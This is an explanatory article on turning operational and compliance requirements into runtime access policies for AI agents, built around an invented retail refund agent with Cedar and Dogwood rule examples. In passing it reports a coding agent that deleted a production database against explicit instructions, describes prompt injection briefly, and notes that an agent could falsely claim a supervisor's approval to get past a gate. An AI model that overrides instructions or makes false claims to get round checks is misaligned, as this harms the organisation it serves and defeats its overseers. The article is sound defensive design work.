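# Generating access policies for AI agents from operations and compliance requirements

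## What an access policy for an AI agent does

An access policy for an AI agent is a set of rules that determines whether each action the agent attempts through other software is allowed, refused or held for a person to review. The agent is a program built around a large language model. A user or an organisation gives it a goal, and the model picks the steps one at a time as results come in. The model itself can only produce text, so the agent acts through tools, which are functions that other systems provide, such as looking up an order or refunding a payment. The access policy governs tool calls, which are the agent's requests to run a named function with given arguments.

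### An invented refund agent

Suppose a retailer puts an agent on its customer-support line. The retailer and everything about it are invented. The agent has five tools:

- `find_customer` looks a customer up and checks the identifying details the customer gave.
- `get_order` returns the contents, price and status of an order.
- `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` pays money back.
- `update_address` changes the delivery address on file.
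- `send_email(to, body)` sends a message.

The retailer's server publishes these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting tools to agents. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the standard's July version, puts downloads of the main development kits at close to half a billion a month. The specification from Model Context Protocol has the agent's software ask the server for a list of tools. The server answers with a name and an input schema for each tool, usually alongside a plain-language description. The input schema is the published description of the arguments a tool accepts. For the refund tool the entry might read:

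```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund part or all of an order",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

With this schema, the server can reject a call that omits the amount or gives it as a word, but it accepts a refund of $50,000 because 50,000 is a number. The schema describes the form of a call but doesn't specify who may make it, for how much, or after what checks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes the list of available tools, which shows what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which governs what it may do.

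The retailer's written requirements supply that missing part. They come to six clauses, a clause being one sentence or item of a source document that states a single requirement:

1. Authenticate the customer before any action.
2. Refunds up to $200 run; those above $200 and up to $1,000 need a supervisor; refuse those above $1,000.
3. Refund only to the original payment method.
4. Confirm changes with the customer.
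5. Send no customer records outside the company.
6. Treat complaints sympathetically.

Clause 2 is an operational requirement. The retailer chose the amounts, wrote them into the support team's procedures, and can raise them at any time. Runbooks, the step-by-step instructions staff follow in recurring situations, also contain such limits and procedures. Clause 5 is a compliance requirement because it comes from the retailer's duties under data protection law, which the retailer cannot change. Security standards and contracts also produce compliance requirements.

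The difference matters to anyone writing rules, because operational requirements usually correspond more directly to a tool call. A refund limit, for example, already contains a number to compare with an argument. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, classes the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the US health-privacy law HIPAA as requirements that a machine cannot currently enforce directly. Somebody must first break such a law down into smaller requirements. Clause 5 already comes from such a breakdown, but it oversimplifies, since data protection law allows some disclosures.

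### One call, from proposal to result

A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her $140 back. The agent looks her up, fetches the order, and asks whether it should issue the refund, and she says yes. The model then produces a call to `issue_refund` with her order number and the amount 140. This call is structured text, and no money moves until the software around the model sends it to the retailer's server.

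The gate is the component on that path, outside the agent, that checks each tool call against the policy before the call runs. A commercial example is *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an Amazon Web Services product that intercepts traffic through its gateways and evaluates each request against stored rules before the agent gets access to the tool.

To judge the refund, the gate needs the call and some facts about what came before it. The call contains the tool's name, the order number and the amount. The facts come from the record of the conversation, which shows that `find_customer` returned a match, `get_order` returned a price of $140, and the customer agreed. Rules refer to such facts through predicates, which are named conditions that are true or false of a call and the recorded facts, such as "customer is authenticated". *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a system that turns written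 policies into gates, accepts facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages, never from the model's claims. Without that restriction, an agent could get a $900 refund past the gate by writing that a supervisor had agreed to it.

If the rules allow the call, the gate passes it to the server, the server runs the function, and the result goes back to the model, which tells the customer that her refund is on the way. If the rules block the call, the server never receives it. The gate still has to tell the model that the call failed, or the model may report a refund that never took place. MCP already defines an error result with a readable message that the model can use to correct a call and try again, and a gate can report its refusals the same way.

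The rule determines how much of a call the gate has to read. The July 2026 version of MCP puts the tool's name in a header of each web request, so a gateway can block all calls to `issue_refund` without reading the request body. MCP also lets a server copy chosen arguments into headers, but only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values. The schema above declares the amount as a number that may have decimals, so a gate that enforces clause 2 has to read the request body.

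### Allow, block, escalate

A policy for this agent needs three outcomes: allow, which lets a call run; block, which refuses it; and escalate, which holds it until a named person or role approves or refuses it. Clause 2 uses all three. Refunds of up to and including $200 run, those above $200 and up to and including $1,000 wait for a supervisor, and the gate blocks any above $1,000.

Many gates have only two of these outcomes built in. The rules in AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* either permit or forbid a call, and the gate of Yu and colleagues returns allow or block. An organisation can still get the effect of escalation by forbidding the call unless the record shows an approval. AWS offers conditions on earlier events in a session, which can require an approval before a transfer. Other software must then do the rest of the work, such as finding a supervisor, showing her the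 request and resuming the call after she answers.

Under default deny, the gate refuses any call that no rule permits. AWS's engine works this way and, according to AWS, denies everything when it has no policies. The alternative, allowing any call that no rule forbids, makes mistakes harder to notice. If the retailer forgets to permit `update_address` under default deny, customers who have moved house will complain within a day. Under the alternative, a missing prohibition can go unnoticed until an agent makes the call it should have blocked.

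AWS adds a principle for rules that disagree: a prohibition overrides a permission. Written out, the gate allows a call *c* exactly when

(some permit rule matches *c*) and (no forbid rule matches *c*).

Prohibitions are useful even when the gate refuses everything by default because, according to AWS, permissions tend to be broader than their writers intended. Suppose the retailer's billing team adds a rule that lets the agent refund any disputed order, and a disputed order comes to $1,500. The new rule permits the refund, but the gate still blocks it because a prohibition covers refunds above $1,000. The billing team did not have to know about that limit. AWS recommends prohibitions particularly for compliance requirements. When refunds can also be escalated to a supervisor, block must override escalate, and escalate must override allow. Otherwise, a supervisor could approve a refund that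 the retailer meant nobody to make.

Default deny blocks anything the policy doesn't mention, but it leaves open how much the policy should permit. The usual answer is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its work requires. The refund agent gets no tool for deleting customers, and the tools it does get should be restricted too. For example, `send_email` accepts any address, but the agent needs only the customer's address to tell her about her refund. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent, unlike an ordinary program, can often reach the same goal in several ways that need different permissions. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can either process them locally or send a larger set to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan and still exceed what the task required.

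### A rule in the instructions and a rule in the gate

The retailer could more simply omit the gate, paste its six clauses into the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation), and rely on the model to follow them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in production systems and found that 5 of them rely on the model to comply with written text, including the rules files of the coding assistants Claude Code and Cursor.

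Baracaldo calls relying on instructions to the model alone "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after its user had clearly told it to change nothing. The instruction failed because it was only part of the model's input, and no other component stood between the model's output and the database. Baracaldo gives reasons to expect more such failures. Models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them, and a harmless fault such as a missing file can lead an agent to take unauthorized actions. They are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent will read, such as an e-mail or a web page, and the model treats it as an instruction. Yu and colleagues tested an agent that had an airline's written policy in its prompt but no gate, and report that it broke the policy, read strictly, in about two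 thirds of its state-changing calls. Amazon, which sells a gate, also says that agents make serious mistakes "even with careful prompting".

A rule in the gate does not depend on the model in this way. Even if an injected e-mail changes what the model requests, a call for $5,000 still reaches the gate as a call for $5,000. The protection covers only calls that pass through the gate, and it is only as good as the rules and the facts they use. If the agent can reach the payment system by another path, clause 2 has no effect on calls made that way.

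The prompt is still useful. Baracaldo does not object to describing the policy there as guidance, as long as nobody mistakes the description for enforcement, and an agent that has the refund limits in its prompt will presumably attempt fewer refunds that the gate would block. Some requirements can only go in the prompt. Clause 6, for example, requires sympathy, but none of the five tools has an argument that records whether a reply was sympathetic. For requirements this loose, Baracaldo accepts that the best available methods are probabilistic ones, which steer or check a model's output without a guarantee.

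### Where the practice comes from

Access control is much older than AI agents. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) proposed attaching permissions to roles and presented this as a better fit for non-military organisations than leaving access to individual users' discretion. An administrator defines a supervisor's permissions once, then adds people to the role or removes them. *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, from the US standards agency NIST, attributes the model's spread to the administrative cost it saves in large networks. The model became a US standard in 2004. A role can include permission to issue refunds, but a limit such as "up to $200, for an authenticated customer" depends on the particular request. Attribute-based access control handles such limits. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), writing for US federal agencies, defined it as basing decisions on attributes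 of the person or program making the request, the thing requested, the operation and sometimes the surroundings, such as the time of day. Security engineers also moved the rules out of application programs and into separate files, in languages made for the purpose, a practice now known as policy as code. In the resulting design, as Baracaldo describes it, one component intercepts the request, another decides, and the rules are stored separately, so an organisation can change a rule without changing the application. The gate for an AI agent uses the same design, with a language model making the requests.

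### Why writing the rules by hand became a bottleneck

Writing access rules by hand was already a burden before AI agents. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) cites earlier findings that translating written access requirements into formal policy is laborious, expensive and error-prone, and that ambiguous source documents lead to inconsistent enforcement. Attempts to automate the translation began well before current language models.

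Writing access rules takes more work for an agent than for conventional software. In conventional software, a programmer has fixed in advance which function calls which, so the rule writer can see what requests the program will make. An agent works out its sequence of calls while it runs, as Zhou and Zhang stress, so the rules have to cover any tool with any arguments in any order. For the refund agent, the rule writer has to check 30 pairs of a clause and a tool (six times five) and decide whether the clause governs the tool and under what condition, even though in most pairs it doesn't. At 200 clauses and 40 tools there are 8,000 pairs, and each new tool adds 200. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* makes the related complaint that rules fixed in advance are enforced reliably but quickly become outdated as an agent's set of tools grows.

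The people who know the requirements also rarely know how to write the rules. A compliance officer can explain the purpose of clause 5 but may not know the rule language, which, according to AWS's own documentation, "requires learning formal syntax". A developer who has learned the syntax may not know which disclosures the company's lawyers consider lawful. Yu and colleagues, discussing an earlier system with four hand-made gates, conclude that the bottleneck "simply moves from the model to the policy engineer". Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) similarly argue in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that hand-coded enforcement does not scale to the breadth of real policies. Both groups are promoting their own systems, but their complaint is consistent with the older record.

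A language model can judge each request as it arrives, without fixed rules. *MetaPermit* (2026) acknowledges that this scales to requests nobody foresaw, but the decision then depends on the model's understanding of the task, and similar requests can get different answers from one run to the next. This makes the approach poorly suited to enforcing a refund limit. Alternatively, a language model can draft fixed rules from the written requirements before the agent goes live. The gate will then apply those rules, including any errors, because it cannot detect when a rule makes no sense.

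## Sorting requirements into those a tool call can be checked against

A gate can use only the proposed call and the recorded facts. Many requirements depend on something else, such as whether a delay was reasonable or whether somebody files a report next week. Trying to turn one of these into a check puts an error into the policy before anyone drafts a rule. The team therefore starts by sorting the requirements. It gathers the source documents, splits them into clauses, resolves the cross-references and exceptions, and works out what information would settle whether a given call complies with each clause.

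### From documents to clauses

For the invented retailer, the sources would include the support procedures, the refund runbook, the contract with its card processor, and consumer and data protection law. The laws themselves belong among the sources even if the company has summarized them, because summaries leave out exceptions, as clause 5 on customer records did.

AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* gives practical advice on preparing such documents. The product checks a chatbot's answers, not tool calls, but most of the advice still applies. AWS recommends cutting boilerplate and appendices that contain no rules, turning complicated tables into plain sentences, splitting a handbook that covers unrelated subjects, and starting with a small subset of the rules. It also suggests having a language model rewrite legal prose as if-then statements. Each statement keeps all its conditions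 and exceptions, and includes a quotation or paraphrase of its source and a label for whether the source states the rule or the model inferred it. The model lists ambiguities separately, and a person compares the result with the original. Cutting legal texts requires some care because an article of definitions may contain no rules but still determine the meaning of every rule that uses its terms.

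Each clause should keep a precise reference to its source, such as "refund runbook, version 7, section 3.2", so that people know which rules to revisit when the runbook changes. A clause that is "subject to section 9" should include the relevant part of section 9. A prohibition should likewise include its exceptions, because a drafter who receives an exception later, as a separate clause, will probably already have written a rule that blocks the excepted cases.

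### What the gate would have to know

The team can then ask what a person would need to know to decide whether a call complies. The answers fall into six classes:

- Who is acting: "only the support agent may issue refunds" depends on the agent's identity and role.
- The tool and its arguments: a refund limit compares `amount` with a number.
- Facts about the case: "no refunds on personalised goods" depends on what the customer ordered.
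- What happened earlier in the run: "authenticate first" depends on whether `find_customer` has returned a match.
- Where data came from and where it goes: "send no customer records outside the company" depends on the source of the text in an e-mail and on its recipient.
- Matters of judgement: "treat complaints sympathetically" depends on somebody's opinion of the reply.

Many clauses need several of these, and the team should write down every item, because the one that is hardest to get determines how checkable the clause is. Even a clearly worded clause may depend on a fact that isn't recorded anywhere. AWS rightly gives "Items must be in original packaging" as part of a well-written refund rule, but none of the refund agent's five tools reports the state of the packaging.

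### Policies as functions of a path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a formal version of much of this classification. They define each policy *j* as a function

π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

*A* is the agent, including registered details such as its purpose and owner. *P_i* is the path so far, meaning the agent's completed steps with their inputs and outputs. *s\** is the proposed next step, which has a type and an input but no output yet. Σ is shared state, which holds facts about the organisation's other agents that this agent's path doesn't contain. The function returns the probability that running *s\** would violate the policy. For most practical policies, this probability is 0 or 1. Clause 1, for example, returns 1 if *s\** calls anything other than `find_customer` and *P_i* contains no successful match.

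In this framework, conventional access control is the special case that uses only the agent and the type of step. It can block all of an agent's e-mails, but it can't block only those that follow a read of confidential data, because that condition depends on *P_i*. Some conditions also depend on Σ. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent that has read about a pending deal delegates a task to a trading agent, and each stays within its own permissions. Only a record covering both agents shows that information may have passed between the two sides.

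A policy that depends only on *A* can be decided before the task starts, because nothing the agent does during the task will change the answer. Three of the paper's eight example policies fit this description: the agent's definition must match the registered version, its documentation must be complete, and it must run within permitted hours. Checking these once avoids a check at every step and keeps an unsuitable agent from starting. The third example is doubtful because it also depends on the time, and a task that starts five minutes before the permitted hours end can still be running afterwards.

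Kaptein and colleagues propose that the gate keep a few running values, such as whether an approval has occurred and how sensitive the data read so far has been, so that it doesn't have to reread the whole path at each step. A sorted list of clauses therefore also specifies what the gate has to record. For the refund agent, that would include whether the customer is authenticated, what she agreed to, and how much the retailer has already refunded on the order.

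The probabilities are less useful for now. Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies into one score, 1 − ∏(1 − π_j), which they describe as the probability of at least one violation. This is correct only if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a score of about 0.65, so a gate can stop a step that no single policy would have stopped, a problem they acknowledge. All three work at Kyvvu, and they also acknowledge that the scores in its product measure severity and have not been calibrated against real violation rates. The paper contains no experiments. Its classification of inputs is useful without the probabilities, and checking a refund limit requires only a yes or no answer.

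### Permissions, prohibitions, obligations and exemptions

Clauses also differ in their effect on an action. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories from deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. A permission allows an action and a prohibition forbids it. An obligation requires an action, often because something else has happened. A dispensation, the paper's term for an exemption, releases somebody from an obligation.

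All four occur in their example of a payments agent at a US financial firm. The agent may not make a high-value payment on its own, but it may do so if a treasury officer approves. A permitted payment above a reporting threshold creates an obligation to file a report with the authorities within 15 days. The law waives this obligation if the other party belongs to an exempt class. The exemption does not lift the prohibition, so the agent still needs the treasury officer's approval.

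Refusing calls can enforce prohibitions but not obligations to act, because an organisation can violate those by doing nothing. For example, Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires the organisation responsible for personal data to notify the supervisory authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If an agent makes no calls for 72 hours, the gate has nothing to refuse. It could block all the agent's other work until the report goes out, but that wouldn't send the report.

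Joshi and colleagues therefore separate issuing an obligation from fulfilling it. Their system registers the duty when it permits the action that triggers it, sets a deadline, and alerts somebody if the deadline passes. Monitoring and audit still have to establish whether the duty was fulfilled. Article 33 is harder than their example because the trigger is the company's awareness of a breach, which need not involve a tool call, so some other process has to start the deadline. The article also exempts breaches that are "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms, which somebody has to judge. The deadline may also change, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises a Commission proposal to extend it to 96 hours.

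An obligation also needs a matching permission. Baracaldo notes that a process may lack the privileges to complete a duty, and default deny makes this easy to cause by accident.

Duties that come before an action are easier to enforce. A gate can treat the obligation "Authenticate the customer before any action" as a prohibition on acting for an unauthenticated customer, because a violation would be a call that the gate can refuse.

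### One article of consumer law

Suppose the invented retailer also sells online to customers in the EU. Article 13 of the Consumer Rights Directive sets out what a trader owes a consumer who withdraws from an online purchase. Other rules cover faulty goods, such as the customer's broken kettle. The Directive takes effect through national laws, so the retailer's clause list should cite those laws. To show how the sorting works, it is enough to use the Directive's own wording, from the consolidated version on EUR-Lex (2022).

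The trader must reimburse all payments, including delivery, without undue delay and at most 14 days after the day it learns of the withdrawal. This is an obligation with a deadline, so it needs a timer and a responsible person. The gate can still check the amount and escalate the call if the agent proposes a refund smaller than the price plus delivery. The trader need not repay the extra cost of a delivery option more expensive than its cheapest standard one, so the check must take into account which option the customer chose. The retailer's `get_order` doesn't provide this, because it returns only the contents, price and status.

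The refund must go to the original means of payment unless the consumer has expressly agreed otherwise and pays no fee as a result. This is a prohibition with an exception, which is close to something a gate can enforce, but `issue_refund` takes only an order number and an amount, so the call doesn't show where the money will go.

A trader that has not offered to collect the goods may withhold the refund until it receives them or the consumer supplies evidence of sending them back, whichever comes first. The retailer has to decide whether to use this right. If it does, the rule must allow the refund once either condition is met. A gate that waits for the warehouse to record a delivery would hold some refunds longer than the law allows, because a consumer can supply evidence of posting before the goods arrive. Deciding whether a blurred photograph of a receipt counts as evidence takes judgement.

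The cross-references add further conditions. Article 11 lets the consumer withdraw by any "unequivocal statement", which somebody has to interpret. The exclusions in Article 16 include personalised goods and sealed hygiene products that the buyer has opened. The order record can identify a personalised mug, but somebody has to inspect the returned product to see whether the seal is broken. The 14 days may also start outside the agent's conversation. Consumers can withdraw by form or e-mail, and since 19 June 2026 online shops have also had to provide a withdrawal function on their site or app, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*.

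So the gate can check the amount and, with a better tool, the destination. It can also enforce a waiting condition if the retailer wants one. It cannot enforce the article's main duty, which is to pay on time, and a strict gate can even hinder timely payment. Clause 2 blocks refunds above $1,000, but a customer who validly withdraws from a $1,500 purchase is still owed her money, so the block is lawful only if someone else at the retailer pays her within the 14 days.

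### Finding a place for the rest

A clause that can't serve as a gate check may still bind the company. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes a method for deciding where such a clause belongs. Koch developed it for standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI systems. These standards set objectives and management duties but define no policy language or set of actions, and Koch argues that an organisation can satisfy one while its agent lacks meaningful controls at runtime.

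Koch's method has five steps: extract the objective, rewrite it in a fixed form, score how well a runtime check could enforce it, assign it to a layer, and name the evidence and the owner. The fixed form is a tuple of seven fields: actor, action, resource, condition, decision, evidence and owner. The middle part of clause 2 would become:

(refund agent, issue a refund, company funds, amount above $200 and up to $1,000, escalate, record of the supervisor's decision, head of customer support)

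The last field, which names the clause's owner, is easy to leave blank. A blank there is a warning sign, because no one can settle what an unowned clause means.

A requirement scores high when the harm must be prevented in advance, a machine can access the relevant facts before the action, and the rule is precise and needs little judgement. The score also rises when mistakes are hard to undo and the outcome is easy to log. Each requirement can be assigned to one or more of four layers. Governance objectives set out the intent, thresholds and exceptions. Design-time constraints determine which tools and credentials the agent gets. The runtime layer contains the gate, and the assurance layer contains logs, audits and incident reviews. Unclear or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.

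Koch applies the method to a hypothetical purchasing agent. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" scores high, and so does a requirement for human approval above €5,000. The requirement that supplier rankings remain "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low, and Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. A team could instead have the gate refuse any order that gives one supplier more than 40% of the month's business, but that would enforce a different requirement. Koch regards a badly placed runtime rule as a design failure even when it executes correctly.

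Standards often leave the organisation to supply the facts that a tool call is checked against. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, includes the control "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", which Joshi and colleagues translate into prohibitions under default deny. That translation seems right, but a gate cannot check a call against it until the organisation has written down which actions it authorises. Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards and has not tested the method on a deployed agent. Koch's rubric also gives no weights to its criteria, so two reviewers could reasonably place the same clause in different layers.

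### The refund agent's clauses, sorted

| Clause | Information needed | Class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authenticate the customer before any action | A match from `find_customer` | Earlier steps | Enforceable |
| 2. Refund limits | `amount`, earlier refunds on the order, any supervisor approval | Arguments, case facts, earlier steps | Enforceable |
| 3. Refund only to the original payment method | Destination of the money | Arguments | Missing fact: the tool has no such argument |
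| 4. Confirm changes with the customer | Her agreement to this particular change | Earlier steps | Enforceable if the record links her answer to the call |
| 5. Send no customer records outside the company | Recipient, and source of the text in `body` | Data flow | Missing fact: nothing labels the text; the gate can check only the recipient |
| 6. Treat complaints sympathetically | An opinion of the reply | Judgement | Not enforceable by the gate; use the prompt and later reviews |

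Two of the enforceable clauses need to be fixed first. Read literally, clause 1 blocks `find_customer`, the tool that authenticates the customer, so the agent could never do anything. Clause 2 doesn't specify whether the $200 limit applies to each call or each order. If it applies to each call, an agent can refund $300 in two payments of $150 without a supervisor.

The best way to enforce clause 3 is outside the gate, with a payment server that can only return money to the original method, so that the agent cannot violate the clause. Checking clause 5 requires a record of where text came from. One of the example policies from Kaptein and colleagues labels each completed step with the sensitivity of its data and scores any later external message accordingly. The retailer could use a cruder rule under which an agent that has read a customer's record may e-mail only that customer. Even this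 requires an exception to clause 5, because the customer is also outside the company.

### Vague words, conflicting documents and unwritten practice

AWS gives "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" as an example of a sentence too vague to extract a rule from. Nobody can sort it, because it contains no condition to look for. Vagueness is harder to notice in a clause that seems precise. "Confirm changes with the customer" clearly covers a new address, but may or may not cover a refund. Baracaldo distinguishes strict definitions, such as a list of forbidden words, from fuzzy ones, such as "prevent hateful speech", and suggests that using both can make sense. The danger is replacing one with the other without saying so. A word list misses hateful sentences made of ordinary words, and readers of a compliance report that mentions only the list wouldn't see that gap.

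Conflicts between documents are often noticed only when someone compares clauses from different departments. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an organisation that forbids exporting any dataset, a project that permits exporting one, and a subpoena that overrides the prohibition. They want the policy to state explicitly which rule has priority and on whose authority. A simpler convention is that a prohibition always wins. This works when the other rule is a permission, since refusing violates neither, but it fails when the other rule is an obligation. In Baracaldo's example, an agent is forbidden to send e-mail but must alert an emergency contact if a user is in danger of self-harm, so refusing to send the message violates its duty. During sorting, the team should record the conflict and refer it to someone with authority over both documents.

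The documents don't record unwritten practice. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" in financial firms, where staff gradually relax confirmation requirements and raise thresholds until the agent has far more authority than anyone formally approved. Employees' authority can grow the same way. Suppose the retailer's supervisors have for years let staff refund up to $250 in December without asking. A rule drafted from clause 2 would send all those refunds to the supervisors. Logs can reveal the habit, but they can't show whether it is a sensible exception or a lapse. The owner of the clause has to decide whether to write the December limit into the procedure or end the practice.

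## Choosing how rules are written and what decides each call

After sorting its clauses, the team has to write the enforceable ones in a form the gate can run. Fixed rules, written in a policy language or ordinary code, always give the same answer for the same call and recorded facts. Alternatively, the team can leave a clause in plain English and let a language model, called a judge model, read the call and the rule and decide. These forms differ in what they can express, whether they can be analysed before use, what each decision costs, and what happens when a fact is missing.

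### The refund limits in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source authorization language from AWS and the basis of the company's gate for agents, which became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The invented retailer's clause 2 takes three Cedar rules:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
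  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 20000 };

permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.amount <= 100000 &&
  context.facts.supervisor_approved
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount > 100000 };
```

The first word of each rule gives its effect. The lines in brackets name the actor, the operation, and the thing acted on. A bare `principal` or `resource` matches anything, so both permissions apply only to the refund agent, but the prohibition applies to any program that issues refunds. The `when` line holds the condition. In this example, `context.input` contains the call's arguments, and `context.facts` contains what the retailer's gate has recorded, such as a supervisor's approval of this refund.

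The amounts are in cents because Cedar's `<=` compares whole numbers, so the retailer would first have to change `amount` in the input schema to an integer. If the tool still takes amounts in dollars, the $200 limit becomes $20,000.

The prohibition is there for permissions that someone adds later, such as the billing team's rule for disputed orders.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no state. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, this is why decisions finish in linear time in common cases and why software can analyse the rules before use. The gateway can also identify tools that the rules would always deny and omit them from the list it gives the agent.

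AWS also distinguishes values by their source. In its bulk discount example, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's call. A rule can limit an amount the model supplies, but it can't ensure that a statement the model supplies is true. If the retailer added a `goods_returned` argument to the refund tool, the agent could fill in "true" even if the goods hadn't been returned.

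Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine, can express similar rules. Joshi and colleagues, who propose a rival language, object that in both languages a rule about health records has to list every type of record that counts. In their language, a policy writer can state once that a paediatric oncology record is a kind of health record, and every rule about health records then covers it. This matters little for a retailer with five tools, but more for a hospital, which may have hundreds of record types.

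A prohibition can fail to block a call when a fact is missing. Cedar ignores a rule whose condition it can't evaluate, for example because the call lacks an argument. Under default deny, ignoring a permission is harmless, but ignoring a prohibition may let the call through under a broader permission. Yu and colleagues describe the same problem in their own gate. When a fact is missing, a rule that requires it blocks the call, while a rule that blocks based on that fact silently lets the call through. They therefore prefer rules that require the fact when checking confirmations and authorizations. The retailer should do the same and write "block unless the record shows authentication" rather than "block if the record shows a failed authentication".

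### Why "authenticate first" needs recorded state

Clause 1 depends on an earlier match from `find_customer`, but Cedar evaluates only the current request. If customers log in on the retailer's website, the login token can carry their identity and plain Cedar can check it. For customers who write in without logging in, either the gate must record the match or the rule language must support checks on earlier calls.

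Dogwood extends Cedar in this way. AWS had released it as open source by August 2026, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reported. In Dogwood, the retailer could write clause 1 for refunds as:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"find_customer"::response{
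    output.matched: true
  }
};
```

Here `::response` means the result of a completed call, and `formerly within 1h` matches any such result from the past hour. The rule blocks every refund until the history contains a match.

AWS writes a similar requirement as a `permit` rule in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. A bank's agent may transfer money only if it has verified the caller's identity for the same account in the past 15 minutes. This works as long as no other rule permits transfers, because any one permission is enough to allow an action. At the retailer, an authentication rule written as a permission would do nothing because the $200 rule already permits small refunds to anyone.

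The bank's rule also checks that the account number in the transfer matches the one in the identity check. The retailer's rule above has no such check, so an agent could authenticate one customer and refund another's order. To prevent this, the retailer needs `get_order` to return the ID of the customer who placed the order, so that a rule can compare it with the authenticated customer's ID.

Dogwood can also count and add up earlier calls, but only within a single session, and AWS's *Temporal policies* limits each look back to 24 hours. The software that calls the gateway supplies the session ID, and a new ID starts an empty history. A $300 refund split into $150 on Monday and $150 on Tuesday would therefore stay under the limit. The retailer would do better to have the order record return the amount already refunded. Sums also depend on which events the rule includes. The bank's cap on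 transfers includes blocked attempts in its total, and a refund cap written that way would let a blocked request for $5,000 use up the customer's allowance.

Such a rule is only as reliable as the record it relies on. Yu and colleagues' gate accepts only tool results and the user's turns, not the agent's claims. Even a user's turn should count only for things the user has authority over. The customer's "yes" establishes that she agrees to the new address, but her message that a supervisor has approved a $900 refund doesn't show that the supervisor did. Yu and colleagues also let each confirmation cover only one write. If the write fails, the agent has to ask again before retrying, because an agent that keeps retrying can drift far from what the user approved.

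### Getting a third outcome from allow and deny

Cedar returns the same "deny" for a $500 refund without approval as for a $5,000 refund. A team that runs Cedar in its own gate can tell the two apart by evaluating each denied call again with `supervisor_approved` set to true. If the second result is "allow", the call lacks only a supervisor's approval, so the gate holds it and sends it to a supervisor. If the result is still "deny", the gate blocks the call. The second evaluation doesn't execute the call, and it keeps supervisors from receiving requests that would be denied even with their approval. For example, a $500 refund for an unauthenticated customer is denied both times if the policy includes clause 1.

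With a managed gateway that evaluates each call once, the agent can request approval through another tool. AWS gives an example rule that forbids refunds above $500 unless the history contains a supervisor's approval of the same charge from the past 30 minutes. The gateway denies the refund, the agent calls `request_approval`, the tool returns the supervisor's answer, and the agent retries the refund. The policy must also permit `request_approval`. Without that permission, every refund above $500 is blocked, because AWS records the denied approval request as an error and the refund rule only matches a response.

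AWS's rule has two gaps. It ties the approval to a charge but not to an amount, so a supervisor who meant to approve a $600 refund has also approved one for $900. The approval also stays valid for the rest of its 30 minutes after the first refund, so a second refund on the same charge would pass. The retailer's version should require the amount to match and let each approval be used for only one payment, as Yu and colleagues do with confirmations.

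Other languages support a third outcome directly. A Rego rule can return any value, including "escalate". The rule language in *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) gives each rule a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. The enforcement step can be a request for the user's confirmation. For clause 2, the confirmation would have to come from a supervisor, because the user is the customer who wants the money.

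### Datalog, guard code and solvers

Some clauses depend on how one piece of data led to another. Clause 5, on customer records, would need a rule such as "a text is confidential if it comes from a customer record, or if it derives from a confidential text". Neither Cedar nor a fixed number of look-backs can handle this definition, because it refers to itself. Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from recorded ones, handles it easily. FORGE, a system described by Yu and colleagues, stores an agent's run as a graph of which events caused which and checks Datalog rules against it. The graph is the weak point, because everything in a model's context may influence what it writes. If the graph records every possible influence, every e-mail the agent writes after reading one customer record counts as confidential.

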